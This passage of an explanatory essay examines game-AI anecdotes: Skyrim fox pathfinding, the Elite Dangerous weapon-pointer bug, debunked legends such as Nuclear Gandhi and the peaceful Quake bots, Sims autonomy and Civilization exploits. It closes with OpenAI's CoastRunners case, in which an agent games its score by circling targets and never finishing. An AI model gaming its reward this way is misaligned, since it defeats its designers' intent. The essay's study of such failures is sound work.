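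An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a fox has to get 12 triangles away. Each triangle takes 20 metres to cross in open country, but only 2 metres in a camp 60 metres to the east. A fox that runs west must cover 12 × 20 = 240 metres. A fox that runs east crosses three large triangles to reach the camp and nine small ones inside it, for a total of 3 × 20 + 9 × 2 = 78 metres. If the game chooses the shortest run that satisfies the rule, it sends the fox to the camp.

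The effect occurs even if the game doesn't compare routes. A fox that sets off in a random direction and happens to enter the camp will use up its remaining triangles within 18 metres and stop there. If the rule were 100 metres instead of 12 triangles, the camp wouldn't make foxes stop early, because they would have to run 100 metres whichever way they went.

The number of triangles is a proxy for distance, and would be a good one if all triangles were the same size. Counting them may well take less computation than measuring distance. On this map, a fox 78 metres away in the camp scores 12, while a fox 200 metres away in open country scores 10, so the nearer fox is ranked as farther away. This kind of reversal makes a proxy hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues.

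This proxy is easy to miss because it is in the unit of measurement. "Get away from the player" is the right goal for a fox, and a designer who sees the number 12 in a setting will probably read it as a distance. The level designers who used large triangles in the wilderness were following good advice unrelated to foxes. One way to catch the problem is to test the same fox on the same ground with a coarse mesh and then a fine one, and compare how many metres it runs.

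This failure is mild, since the foxes still flee and players gained a legend. Burgess was pleased with the result, which he called gameplay that nobody designed. In a 2025 GamesRadar+ interview, *Ex-Bethesda dev turned indie says "good things often happen by accident"*, he says developers sometimes notice such accidents and can design towards or away from them, and sometimes never notice them.

### What Burgess did and did not confirm

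Journalists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same explanation. On whether foxes lead players to treasure, Kotaku wrote in 2021, "Turns out they do! Well, sort of," while GamesRadar+ calls the theory debunked. Burgess confirmed that the tendency exists and that nobody designed it. He didn't claim that foxes know where treasure is, or say how often they end up near any. PC Gamer points out that the place a fox reaches may hold a group of people or a cave bear instead of loot. The figure of 100 triangles may be only a convenient round number.

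Burgess speaks with some authority about how designers laid out the mesh, but he did not program the pathfinding. Simonet writes in *Fallout 3* that he rewrote Bethesda's system around navmeshes for that game, with several levels of detail so that characters could cross the world while the player was elsewhere. In *Skyrim*, he recalls improving the system for the next game, including its handling of four-legged animals. Both accounts fit what Burgess says, but neither mentions foxes.

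The public documentation gives some reason to doubt the triangle explanation. CreationKit Wiki's *Flee (Procedure)* covers the standard instruction for running away in *Skyrim*. When a character flees from a target, the instruction ends once the character is at least a set distance from every threat, and the page doesn't mention triangles. Both accounts could be true if the game picks a destination by counting triangles but decides when to stop by measuring distance, or if foxes use a separate routine that requires less computation.

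*Skyrim*'s foxes may instead be running toward cover. The navmesh stores information about cover, and the tutorial notes that this affects where characters tend to go when they flee. Fallout3 GECK Wiki's *Combat Flee* describes how a character flees in that earlier game. It first looks for a nearby door to another area, then for cover between 1,536 and 3,072 of the game's distance units from the attacker. If it finds neither, it runs for 2,048 units. Camps and ruins offer plenty of cover, so if *Skyrim*'s foxes respond to cover, they would run to the same places without counting triangles.

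Anyone with the editing tools could test Burgess's explanation by dividing a patch of bare ground, with no cover or treasure, into tiny triangles and chasing foxes near it. If the foxes run to that patch more often than to the ordinary ground around it, the explanation is probably right.

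## Elite Dangerous and other stories in which the AI found nothing

*Elite Dangerous* is a space game in which players share a galaxy with each other and with software-controlled ships (NPCs). In late May 2016 its developer, the British studio Frontier Developments, released an update, The Engineers, that let players earn weapon upgrades and also gave upgraded weapons to NPCs. Players soon complained that NPC ships destroyed them within seconds. According to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016), many players, including experienced ones, no longer dared go out in anything but a combat ship or a very fast one.

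Frontier removed nearly all the NPCs' upgrades while it investigated. Within days Zac Antonaci, its head of community management, wrote in Frontier Developments' *NPC AI update* that a networking issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", producing weapons such as a railgun with the fire rate of a pulse laser. He joked that Frontier didn't think the AI had become sentient "in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) said that the AI "was crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended".

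### How a railgun came to fire 12 shots

Mark Allen, the programmer who found the fault, described it on Frontier's forum before the fix came out. His post, in the thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, does not mention the AI inventing anything.

The game stores the data for each part of a ship in blocks that cover things like power consumption and health. A weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values, including its range, its rate of fire and how fast a beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. Almost any combination is legal, so a designer can make a laser shotgun by setting a pulse laser's rounds per shot to 12.

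Each weapon also keeps a cached pointer, the stored memory address of the weapon's block. Before the update, this pointer always led to a block loaded from the game's files. An upgraded weapon instead needs a block that the game builds from a base weapon plus modifiers, so Allen changed the pointer so that it could lead to either kind of block without the rest of the code having to check which.

In a multiplayer session, one player's machine has authority over an NPC's ship and runs it for everyone. If that player moves out of range, another player's machine takes over. Allen had slightly misunderstood one of the more obscure networking functions. Combined with some performance optimisations, his mistake meant that a particular sequence of events around these handovers could leave an NPC's weapon with a pointer to the wrong block of data. The NPC still had a railgun and all the correct data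 for it, but the pointer led to another weapon's data.

Suppose the cached pointer led to a slugshot, a weapon that fires 12 rounds at once like a shotgun. The code that decides when to fire, how much ammunition and power each shot uses, and how much heat it produces follows the pointer and reads the slugshot's values. It then requests 12 shots. The code that carries out the request doesn't use the cached pointer, so it correctly identifies the weapon as a railgun and fires 12 railgun shots.

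To use invented numbers, if each of a slugshot's 12 pellets does 4 points of damage, a full blast does 48, while a railgun's single shot might do 40. In the hybrid, each of the 12 pellets does railgun damage, for a total of 480. The hybrid also uses only as much power and produces only as much heat as a slugshot, which explains why these NPCs didn't overheat and blow themselves up, as a player in the thread had wondered.

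The extra shots were often only a visual effect but sometimes did real damage, depending on which machine had the fault. Allen had also seen cannons that fired as fast as multicannons, and a huge plasma accelerator that fired every time the screen was redrawn because its pointer led to a beam laser.

Programmers call this kind of error a dangling pointer. It commonly leads to meaningless data, which crashes the program or fails one of its sanity checks, built-in tests for impossible values. In this case the pointer always led to a complete and valid weapon block, so the data passed the checks.

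Players' ships follow the same combat rules and use the same weapon code, but they never had the problem because they never pass to another machine. As Allen put it, it is "rather hard to move out of range of yourself". The lack of transfers may also explain why the public test version of the update hadn't exposed the bug. An NPC that meets only one player has no second machine to move to, and one tester in the thread had spent most of his time playing alone or in a private group, mostly on missions.

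### A bug alongside a real change

The case fails the second of the three questions for judging an apparent exploit: did the AI choose the behaviour because it served an objective? The NPC pilots were trying to win fights, and a twelvefold railgun certainly helped. But they had no action for merging weapons, and the bug combined them whether or not the result was useful. By Allen's account, it could combine almost any two weapons. A slugshot whose pointer led to a railgun's data would presumably have fired one weak pellet at a time, and no player would have complained about that on the forum. This was an ordinary software bug, described first-hand by a programmer who blamed his own misunderstanding.

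Frontier Developments had also deliberately made the NPCs better at fighting. In an earlier post, the studio acknowledged that higher-ranked NPCs were tougher to beat than ever, and that the update had missed the intended balance between challenge and enjoyment. NPCs also pulled players out of fast travel to attack them far more often. When the studio removed the upgraded weapons, it did not change the improved combat AI.

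A player under attack could hardly tell these causes apart. One who lost two large ships within two hours blamed both the weapons and the AI. Frontier's first fix, removing the NPCs' upgrades, didn't separate the causes either. It made the NPCs weaker, but it also made the bug rarer, because hybrids became more common as the number of modified weapons in a session grew.

PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* also lists a fix for a bug that looks more like a specification failure than the superweapons do. Some NPCs were supposed to attack only followers of opposing powers, the game's political factions, but they also attacked players whose power belonged to the same superpower as their own. If the cause was a missing exception in the targeting rule, the NPCs were following their instructions as written but not doing what the designers wanted.

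### From a forum post to an AI incident

Antonaci's statement was accurate about the networking fault, but it described the AI as doing the merging. Journalists built on that wording. PC Gamer wrote that the AI "was building entirely new WMDs". The headline of UploadVR's *Elite's New AI is So Clever it Built Weapons that Shouldn't Exist* (2016) added the AI's intelligence as the cause, and in Futurism's *Is Skynet Real?* the AI "found an opportunity to create super-weapons for itself". *Developers didn't expect NPCs to create super weapons*, a report in the trade magazine MCV, took its version from Kotaku.

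Allen's explanation was already public when Eurogamer and PC Gamer reported that Frontier had released the fix, but both instead quoted Antonaci's, which was shorter and didn't require explaining pointers.

The story then entered the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. According to the database's *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*, the update's AI system "went rogue" and began to create weapons. According to a longer description in the database, the update allowed the AI system to develop the game's adversaries, although the software was for flying enemy ships.

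The entry classifies the problem as "Specification", a label for any system whose behaviour did not match its designer's true intentions. Almost every bug fits that definition. Software assigned a second classification, which puts the same incident under a lack of capability or robustness. That is closer to the truth, though the lack of robustness was in the handling of a pointer.

The eleven reports that support the entry do not all appear to be independent. At least four quote Antonaci, and others are later lists and surveys, including TechRepublic's "Top 10 AI failures of 2016" and a 2018 article on the legal and ethical risks of AI. None of the eleven headlines mentions a pointer or the NPCs that attacked their own side.

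### Gandhi and the number 255

Another bug is more famous but probably never existed. In the strategy game *Civilization* (1991), the player builds an empire from 4000 BC into the space age, against rivals led by historical figures. One of these leaders is Mohandas Gandhi, and players say he threatens the world with nuclear weapons.

*Nuclear Gandhi* (Honeychurch, 2022) describes the supposed cause. Each leader had an aggression score from 1 to about 10, and only Gandhi had a 1. When a civilisation adopted democracy, the game lowered its leader's aggression by 2, which should have taken Gandhi to −1. But the game stored the score as an unsigned byte, which holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255 and wraps round at either end. Gandhi's score therefore became 255, making the most peaceful leader by far the most aggressive. Programmers call wrapping below 0 an integer underflow, or loosely an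 overflow.

The arithmetic is correct. The press article *Why Gandhi is always a warmongering jerk in Civilization* presented the bug as fact, and teachers have used the story to warn programmers against choosing the wrong data type, including in courses at Harvard.

Sid Meier, the game's creator, denied it in his 2020 memoir. "The overflow error never happened at all," he wrote, as quoted by Gaming Retro. He also gave two facts, either of which would rule out the legend. He said that he hadn't used unsigned values for the leaders' traits, according to GAMINGbible, and that a civilisation's form of government had no effect on aggression, according to Game8.

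Brian Reynolds, the lead designer of *Civilization II*, remembers only three levels of aggression in the original game. In Game8's version of his account, Gandhi shared the lowest level with a third of the leaders, while in Honeychurch's version that level was the default for every leader. The two retellings of this debunking differ slightly, but in both, Gandhi had no aggression score that could single him out.

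Players' memories of a nuclear Gandhi had some basis in the game. Kotaku Australia quotes Meier's explanation that Gandhi would eventually use nuclear weapons in a war, as any leader in the game would. One of his main traits was avoiding war, so he often threatened the player as a deterrent. India's focus on science also tended to give him nuclear weapons early. All the leaders used the same lines, so any of them could say that their words were backed by nuclear weapons, but players remembered hearing it from Gandhi.

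Meier traces the underflow explanation to a user named Tunafish, who added it to the website TV Tropes in 2012, 21 years after the game came out. The Day's *Creator of 'Civilization' looks back at one of the longest careers* dates its wider spread to 2014. TV Tropes' *Trivia / Civilization* now lists the story as debunked. By 2012, the developers of *Civilization V* (2010) had, as a joke, given Gandhi the strongest possible preference for nuclear weapons. Players of that game had met a nuclear Gandhi and could easily have attributed him to the original game.

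Meier hadn't checked his denial against the original source code. On a podcast about the memoir, the Video Game History Foundation's *Sid Meier's Episode of the Video Game History Hour!*, he admitted that he hadn't got the code off his old computer and said he almost preferred to leave the matter a mystery. He also recalled that players of *Railroad Tycoon*, another of his games, could overflow their bank balance, so he was capable of writing this kind of bug. The evidence against the legend is therefore two developers' memories, but the legend itself comes from an anonymous addition to a website, which makes it no better sourced than the anecdotes about *Oblivion* that name no developer.

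### The bots that made peace

Unlike the stories about Elite's pilots and Gandhi, the third story is about an AI that stopped fighting. *Quake III Arena* (1999) is a shooter in which players score by killing each other, and computer-controlled players called bots can replace human players.

In 2011 a 4chan user wrote that he had set up a server in 2007 with 16 bots fighting each other and then forgotten about it. Four years later he found them all standing still. HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* retells the rest of his story. The bots turned to watch him as he walked around. When he fired a gun, they ran for the nearest weapons and killed him, and the server crashed. Each bot had supposedly built up a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics, 8 gigabytes in all.

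The story reached the press in July 2013. PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013) attributed it to a gamer on 4chan but described the bots as learning from other players. HuffPost UK warned that the story might be a hoax and later added an update saying the original post had been a joke.

Anyone could have checked the story against *The Quake III Arena Bot* (2001), a thesis for the Delft University of Technology in which Jean-Paul van Waveren, who wrote the bots, had described them in detail twelve years earlier. He explains that they contain no neural networks, the brain-inspired learning systems that several retellings credited them with. A bot decides what to pick up or fire by comparing scores, which depend on such things as its ammunition and the distance to its enemy. The rules behind those scores and the bot's character don't change during play,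 and the same bot is exactly as skilled in every match. All the bots in a game together were allowed no more than a few megabytes of memory, so the files in the story were more than a thousand times too large.

The bots were developed partly through a kind of evolution, which may have helped the story spread. Van Waveren describes tuning their preferences for weapons and items by having a group of bots, perhaps ten, fight a series of duels and then ranking them. He would average the settings of two successful bots, change the result slightly at random, and give it to an unsuccessful one. He could repeat this many times because he could speed up the game's clock. But this was a tool for developers, and nothing like it runs on a server left switched on.

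Crookes (2013), in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world…*, asked Graeme Devine, one of the game's developers, about the story. Devine had a less hopeful explanation. He thought a floating-point error might eventually make bots just stand around. "The bots may not have found peace, they may be blind," he said. Computers store fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the larger a number grows, the less precise it becomes. If a server counts seconds in the usual 32-bit format, then after about 12 days its clock can move only in steps of an eighth of a second.

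The fault Devine had in mind is real. Server operators in the forum thread *Long uptime bug in quake3* describe choppy animation and grenades that bounce too low on servers that have run for a long time. But the fault can't have built up over four years. The bug report *ioq3 server drops off master list after ~23 days* (signaljammed, 2011) quotes server code that disconnects everyone and restarts before the clock overflows. By the estimate in that code, this happens about every 23 days, or some 63 times in four years. Blindness also wouldn't explain why the bots turned to watch their visitor. The event Devine was trying to explain probably never happened. Sanglard's *Quake 3 Source Code Review* confirms that it was van Waveren who built the bots.

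His thesis also contains a true story about software finding something its makers had missed. The bots used an automatically generated map of every place a player could reach. During development, the team sometimes used this map to find places that players could get to but weren't supposed to, and sealed them off.

### What the false cases cost

A collection of examples of game AI that got out of hand could easily include all three of these stories. They aren't evidence about specification failure, because no AI in them found a way to satisfy an objective. They can also make the better cases less credible. A reader who learns that the superweapons came from a pointer error and the peaceful bots were a joke has some reason to doubt the story of the skooma dealer too, even though Pagliarulo was there.

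A wrong explanation also suggests the wrong fix. A studio that thought its NPCs were designing weapons might limit what they could build or lower their drive to win, but neither change would have stopped Allen's railguns from firing 12 shots.

The popular version of the *Elite* story also leaves out the part that would be useful to other developers, which is that valid pieces of data were combined wrongly. A simple range check would have caught the Gandhi bug, had it been real, because 255 lies far outside a scale that ends at about 10. No such check could have caught the railgun, because all its values were proper for a slugshot. The missing test would have compared the block with the weapon using it and flagged any mismatch.

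That comparison is possible because the game has a separate record of which weapon is which. The settings behind an NPC's behaviour often have no such record. In *Oblivion*, 0 and 50 are both valid values for Ohtimbar's responsibility, so software could flag his 0 as a mistake only if somebody at Bethesda had also written down how honest he was supposed to be.

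## The Sims, S.T.A.L.K.E.R. and Civilization: when capable characters spoil the game

A character's AI can work just as its programmers planned and still make the game worse. In Maxis's *The Sims* (2000), the player builds a house for a family of simulated people, called Sims, and manages their daily lives, but the Sims can also look after themselves. PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good* quotes an interview in which Wright, the lead designer, said, "In early versions of the game, the autonomy was too good." Almost anything the player told the Sims to do made them worse off than leaving them alone would have, so there was little reason to play.

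### How a Sim decides what to do

Wright based the method partly on *SimAnt*, his earlier game about ants. Sims respond to objects as the ants responded to scent markers. Each object advertises how much it would satisfy each of a Sim's needs, such as hunger, energy, hygiene, fun and company. According to *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001), a toilet advertises up to 70 points for the bladder, and feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is.

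An internal Maxis document by Jamie Doornbos (1997), *"Find Best Action" Primitive*, explains how an early version turned these advertisements into a choice. A Sim's happiness is the average of its needs, but each need has a cutoff above which further points add nothing. For every available action, the game calculates the Sim's happiness as it stands and again with the advertised points added. The difference is the action's score. The game then reduces the score for distance:

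final score = score ÷ (attenuation × distance + 1)

Attenuation is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how quickly an advertisement fades.

In an example with invented numbers, a Sim has three needs, and a higher number means a need is better satisfied. Each need has a cutoff of 80, and the attenuation is 0.1.

| Object | Need now | Advertised points | Points that count | Rise in average | Distance | Final score |
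|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | Hunger 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| Toilet | Bladder 44 | 70 | 36 | 12 | 5 | 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 |
| Television | Fun 62 | 40 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 6 ÷ 1.2 = 5 |

In Doornbos's version, the Sim always takes the action with the highest score, so it goes to the fridge. If the fridge were 20 squares away, the fridge's score would fall to about 6.7, and the Sim would use the toilet first.

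### Why Maxis made the Sims choose worse

According to PC Gamer, Maxis solved the problem by having each Sim choose at random from its top few priorities. Don Hopkins, who worked on the game, calls this "behavioral dithering" in a Hacker News comment and gives a different reason for it, saying it kept Sims from acting like "perfectly optimized robots". Both reasons may be true. If the Sim in the example chose evenly among its three options, it would go to the fridge only a third of the time and would watch television just as often, even as its bladder filled. PC Gamer blames the change for Sims who wet themselves, or who make a bowl of cereal and wander off before eating it.

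Forbus and Wright describe Sims as choosing whatever maximizes their current happiness, with no random step. They wrote their notes for people learning to build new objects, so they may have simplified the description.

The early Sims had a reasonable objective and met it, but this undermined the designers' intent that the player should have something useful to do. A more accurate measure of happiness would have made the problem worse, so Maxis left the needs unchanged and made the Sims less capable of satisfying them.

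A badly chosen advertisement causes a different problem. As a teaching example, Forbus and Wright converted a shower into a "Joy Booth" that gave Sims fun, a better mood and points toward their need for company. In early versions, Sims kept using it until they collapsed. Even after some tuning, they lost sleep and let their friendships weaken, because the booth satisfied the need for company, a proxy for a social life, without any contact with other Sims. Forbus and Wright wanted the booth to have a hidden drawback of this kind, but not one so severe that Sims collapsed. They warn that it is much harder to balance a whole collection of objects so that Sims use them in natural-looking ways than to make one addictive object.

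*The Sims 4* (2014) still scores actions and picks at random among the best, but it is more likely to pick those with higher scores. This comes from *Q&A with Alleged Lead AI Programmer for Sims 4*, a forum repost of comments apparently by David "Rez" Graham, who was the game's lead AI programmer. If the odds were proportional to the scores in the table, the Sim would choose the fridge about 43% of the time, the toilet 35% and the television 22%.

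The comments also describe a failure caused by frequent rescoring. A Sim might have a conversation and a game both scoring 5. After one remark, it needed company less, so the conversation's score fell to 3 and the Sim left for the game. Designers first forced conversations to last 15 to 30 game minutes, but Sims then couldn't break off to deal with urgent needs. Graham's solution was to account for what the Sim would give up by leaving. The software doubles the conversation's remaining score and subtracts it from the alternative's score, which gives the game 5 − (3 × 2) = −1. The Sim ignores anything at or below zero, so it keeps talking. If it became hungry enough for a meal to score 9, the meal's adjusted score would be 3, and the Sim could leave to eat.

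Maxis reserved the big decisions for the player, so a Sim under the player's control never quits a job or gets married on its own, however high those actions score.

### Plans that players cannot see

Sims still can't plan ahead, for example by deciding to go to bed early so they can exercise before work. In PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer* (2026), Graham says he tried to add planning to *The Sims 4*, as the lead AI programmer of *The Sims 3* had before him. Colleagues always rejected it, and he thinks they were right. One reason is that the game would have to show the player what the Sim was thinking. Graham once watched a man ride an escalator up to the third floor and then ride straight back down. The man had probably gone to the wrong floor, but in a game, people would call it a bug unless the character explained himself.

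According to the reposted comments, when Maxis experimented with planning, playtesters didn't understand what their Sims were doing and felt less in control. Alex Hutchinson, a creative director at Electronic Arts, had made a similar objection in *AI and Designers Discussion*, an email exchange between developers published by Soren Johnson. For *The Sims 3*, programmers were working on Sims that could decide to own a mansion and then find a job, save money and earn promotions until they could buy one. The programmers disagreed with Hutchinson, who thought that players would see only a few of the results and that a script or some semi-random choices would look the same to them.

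Better animation or dialogue might make a plan visible, but it wouldn't answer Graham's other objection. Players of *The Sims* like to make up their own stories, and if the Sims have too much autonomy, he asks, "what is the player doing except watching a fish tank?"

In a 2006 talk about *The Sims 2*, Matt Brown of Maxis argued that what matters is whether characters seem intelligent, and that players usually mistake complicated hidden computation for random behaviour. His team had built an elaborate model of which urinal a Sim would choose. If there were three and the left one was in use, a Sim was supposed to take the right one, unless he had an unusual personality. The model didn't work reliably, so the team replaced it with a random number generator. Players explained the random choices by the Sims' personalities just as readily.

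Wright had also noticed that people read more into a simulation than is there, which he called the "simulator effect" in the Los Angeles Times' *The Wright Stuff for Interactive Entertainment* (2000). But Brown conceded that *The Sims* is an unusually forgiving test, because something interesting has to happen and it hardly matters what.

Another studio kept its complicated AI and explained it to players. Josh Mosqueira, who worked on the strategy game *Company of Heroes*, recalls in Johnson's exchange that people at first found the soldiers chaotic. After the team added about 20,000 lines of speech, people began to admire how the soldiers covered each other, although their AI had not changed.

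### The stalkers who might have finished first

*S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl* (2007), a shooter by the Ukrainian studio GSC Game World, takes place in the Zone, a contaminated area around the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The player is one of many scavengers, called stalkers, who search it for valuable artifacts. A simulation called A-Life controls the others. According to a popular story, they could complete the player's quest. In a version that a reader posted under Johnson's exchange, the screen would go blank after a few days and the game would end because another stalker had completed the quest first.

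Dmitriy Iassenev, who programmed A-Life, confirmed part of this to Champandard and Kumar (2008), in *Inside the AI of S.T.A.L.K.E.R*. Every character had the goal of uncovering the mystery of the Zone. In early versions, characters took quests from dealers, and each completed quest brought them closer to that goal, but the only type of quest was to fetch an artifact. Iassenev says the team "planned" for characters to be able to solve the mystery before the player, or at least to collect some of the information.

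Oleg Yavorsky, the studio's PR director, went further in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Clear Sky*, a 2008 interview about the game's prequel. He said the original concept was that any NPC could complete the game, even ahead of the player, and that the studio had got this "pretty much there". Iassenev is the better source on how much of it worked, since he built it. The two accounts are compatible if the stalkers could do most of what the quest required but not finish it. Neither man describes a stalker who did finish, or mentions a blank screen. GSC clearly wanted rivals who could win and built part of what they needed, but no developer has confirmed the story of players losing to one.

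Yavorsky says GSC gave up the idea because the result was too chaotic for a game with a story. Players would get lost, or reach a level and find that "some stupid NPC" had already been there and ruined the scene. That NPC would have been doing its job well, because its goal didn't include preserving the scene for the player.

GSC cut the simulation back in two ways. First, it changed where characters got their goals. Iassenev had hoped to give them needs for food and sleep and let them choose how to meet them. Instead, the team used "smart terrains", places such as camps and faction bases that attract characters and assign them tasks. A stalker sleeps at a campfire because the camp has assigned him sleep, which Iassenev says "is not the same thing" as getting tired.

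Second, GSC protected the story. Designers fixed how each story scene began and ended, and what the player had to do to complete it. Characters in a scene could still react freely, for example by chasing an intruder and then returning to their posts, according to GamesRadar's *S.T.A.L.K.E.R., part two*. A-Life took over an area only after the player had completed the plot there, project lead Anton Bolshakov explained in GamesRadar's *Bringing the Zone to life*. This constraint kept other stalkers from spoiling a scene without making them less capable.

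Iassenev regretted some of what the game lost. He had enjoyed following a stalker who went from level to level, searching for an artifact, selling it to a dealer and picking up a new quest. He had also watched two unarmed enemies race to some weapons and then, when the weapons turned out to be empty, to the ammunition. If one got there well ahead of the other, the loser panicked. Such races disappeared when GSC gave every character unlimited ammunition.

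### Playing to lose

Opponents in a strategy game raise a harder problem, since they are supposed to compete with the player. Johnson, who worked as a designer and AI programmer on the *Civilization* series, discussed it in his 2008 Game Developers Conference (GDC) talk "Playing to Lose". His summary in Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose* distinguishes "good" AI from "fun" AI and places *Civilization* somewhere between them. According to Kartones Blog's *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, a developer's notes on his presentation, a good AI plays well, perhaps so well that the player never wins, while a fun AI makes players feel they can win if they play well. In the forum thread *Soren Johnson's Blog*, a viewer of one of his talks quotes the aim as "we want the player to win, or at least understand why they lost".

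Fun alone isn't enough in *Civilization*, because the computer's leaders play the same game as the player and have to remain a challenge after the player has mastered it. Johnson argues in the email exchange that they should be able to use every option in such a game, whereas in most shooters it doesn't matter whether enemies can do everything the player can. If the leaders never build submarines, for example, the player has no reason to build cruisers to detect them. Johnson resisted adding units the AI would handle badly, such as paratroops, but later wondered whether that was right, because players love them.

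But Johnson didn't want the computer's leaders to betray allies whenever it suited them, as people do. In a comment on Designer Notes, a viewer recalls one human trick from the talk, accepting a technology in exchange for peace and then invading on the next turn. An AI told only to win would have good reason to do the same, and players would then have little reason to sign a treaty with it.

Capable characters can also spoil shooters. Hutchinson's programmers wanted enemies that never exposed themselves and ran to new cover whenever the player flanked them. Hutchinson wanted a flanked enemy to look shocked and then get shot. An enemy that escapes plays better, but the player loses the reward for a clever move.

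### Players who optimize the fun away

People also pursue objectives too far. In *Water Finds a Crack*, a 2011 column for Game Developer, Johnson wrote that, given the chance, "players will optimize the fun out of a game". His best example is a strategy in *Civilization* that players call "infinite city sleaze". A city can work one tile of land for each of its citizens, plus its home tile. So 100 citizens work 105 tiles if they live in five cities of 20, but 150 if they live in 50 cities of two. Covering the map in tiny cities made even the highest difficulty levels easy to beat, but managing so many cities was a nightmare.

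A smaller flaw rewarded tedious arithmetic. If a technology required 100 research points and a player produced 21 a turn, the player had 105 after five turns, and the game discarded the extra five. Careful players adjusted their tax rates to avoid this waste, and adjusted every city each turn to avoid wasting food and production.

Unlike a Sim, these players knew they were making the game dull, and according to Johnson they often couldn't stop. They wanted both to win and to enjoy themselves, but the game rewarded only winning. This is also a reason to be cautious about using players' scores as rewards for training AI.

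Johnson's team mostly responded by changing what the game rewarded. In *Civilization IV*, each city costs more to maintain as the number of cities grows, so building too many too early cripples the economy. Surplus research points now count toward the next technology, so players gain nothing by adjusting taxes to avoid wasting them.

A fix in *Civilization III* annoyed some of the players it was meant to help. Players of earlier games would reload a saved game after losing a battle and fight it again until they won. *Civilization III* stored the random numbers in the saved game, so the battle came out the same way every time. Some players were relieved, but others missed reloading, and a few thought the game was cheating. The team made the feature optional. Johnson concluded that designers can go too far in removing exploits, and that an exploit may be worth keeping if it is fun and doesn't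 crowd out other ways to play.

### The dispute over emergence

Developers disagree about how much to encourage emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of simpler rules without anybody having written it. At GDC in 2013, the AI specialist Ben Sunshine-Hill argued that designers who make it a priority aren't doing their job. According to Game Developer's *Why you shouldn't rely on emergent behavior in your game AI* (2015), he argued that designers should know exactly why their AI does what it does, and that players should find the AI believable rather than surprising.

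*Letting Go*, a conference panel description on GDC Vault, takes the other side, warning that designers who are reluctant to give up control script too much, which can do more harm than the freedom they feared. Graham, if the reposted comments are his, calls the constant surprises on *The Sims* "a joy". He once saw a Sim wash his plate in the toilet. In *The Sims Medieval*, a colleague found 4,000 horses in his inventory, because acquiring them was one of the few fun things a character could do.

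Andrew Prokhorov, the lead designer of *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*, also wanted a game that constantly surprised its players. In Prokhorov (2004), *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl Designer Diary #8*, he compares it to a wind-up toy that the team would set going and watch. During one early test, a stalker classified himself as an enemy. The game had no animation for pointing a gun at one's own head, so he shot at his feet until he died, and the game reported "enemy successfully terminated". This was probably an ordinary bug, like the one that made the imps in *Dungeon Keeper 2* attack each other, since the mistake was in who counted as an enemy. The team laughed for ten minutes, but Prokhorov listed such bugs among the things to fix before release.

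Prokhorov and Sunshine-Hill disagree less than they seem to. Sunshine-Hill demands that developers understand their AI, and Prokhorov says his team could understand the creatures' behaviour even though it never scripted it. Players can still be surprised by behaviour that developers could explain. The two differ over whether surprising the player is a worthwhile aim, and the answer depends heavily on the game. A plate in the toilet gives a player of *The Sims* a story to tell, whereas a stalker who wanders through a story scene in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* can ruin a story the developers wrote.

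Sunshine-Hill's standard is also hard to meet in a large game. The lead AI designer on *The Sims 4* spent about a week doing nothing but adjusting the values for fun activities. Even if each value is easy to explain, a Sim's choice depends on all of them.

### Judging AI without a score

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed seventeen people who create game agents at big-budget studios, independent studios and industrial research labs. They found unsolved problems in designing, building and evaluating agents. Developers' accounts show why evaluation is difficult when no metric measures fun.

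Graham kept a second computer at his desk that ran *The Sims 4* all day. By watching it, he noticed that the Sims were choosing actions and meeting their needs, but not in the way he wanted. In PC Gamer's *'I took those files and deleted them'* (2026), he remembers thinking, "it's working. I'm just not happy with it." He rewrote the core of the AI at night over about a week, before he had permission, and then spent an hour persuading his boss with the mathematics.

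The team also had automated tests, which could catch code that had stopped working. According to the reposted comments, Graham started a weekly meeting where engineers, the lead AI designer, a producer and testers played the game together to judge behaviour.

How good a game's AI seems depends on who is watching and from where. Mosqueira describes programmers showing him a view from above of soldiers moving cleverly from cover to cover. When he asked for the player's view, the cleverness was no longer visible. Test players can also blame the AI for other faults. Hutchinson had seen people complain that the AI was bad on a level when the real problem was a poor or missing animation.

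Developers may also play differently from their customers. Players of *The Sims 4* have complained that Sims become obsessed with certain activities, including a game machine called BlikBlok. The reposted comments attribute this to the values designers chose, and mention a bug report from before release that BlikBlok was too much fun. They also say that developers play mostly to examine a specific issue, while players get a better sense of the whole game. Someone checking whether Sims will use the machine would see it work every time, but might have to play one family for a long time to notice that the Sims never do anything else.

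## CoastRunners, StarCraft II and NetHack: players' scores used as training rewards

The *Sims 4* team could judge its characters by watching them and arguing about what it saw. Researchers who train agents with reinforcement learning need a numerical reward, and published games often come with a score they can use. A score is a player-facing objective, meaning a goal the game shows to human players. Designers often spend years refining scores to guide people toward playing well, which is partly why games are attractive for training. But Dharna and colleagues warn that a score may not teach an agent well even if it works for people.

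### A boat that never finishes

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progressing around it. OpenAI used the game in an internal test of how well agents learn to race, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

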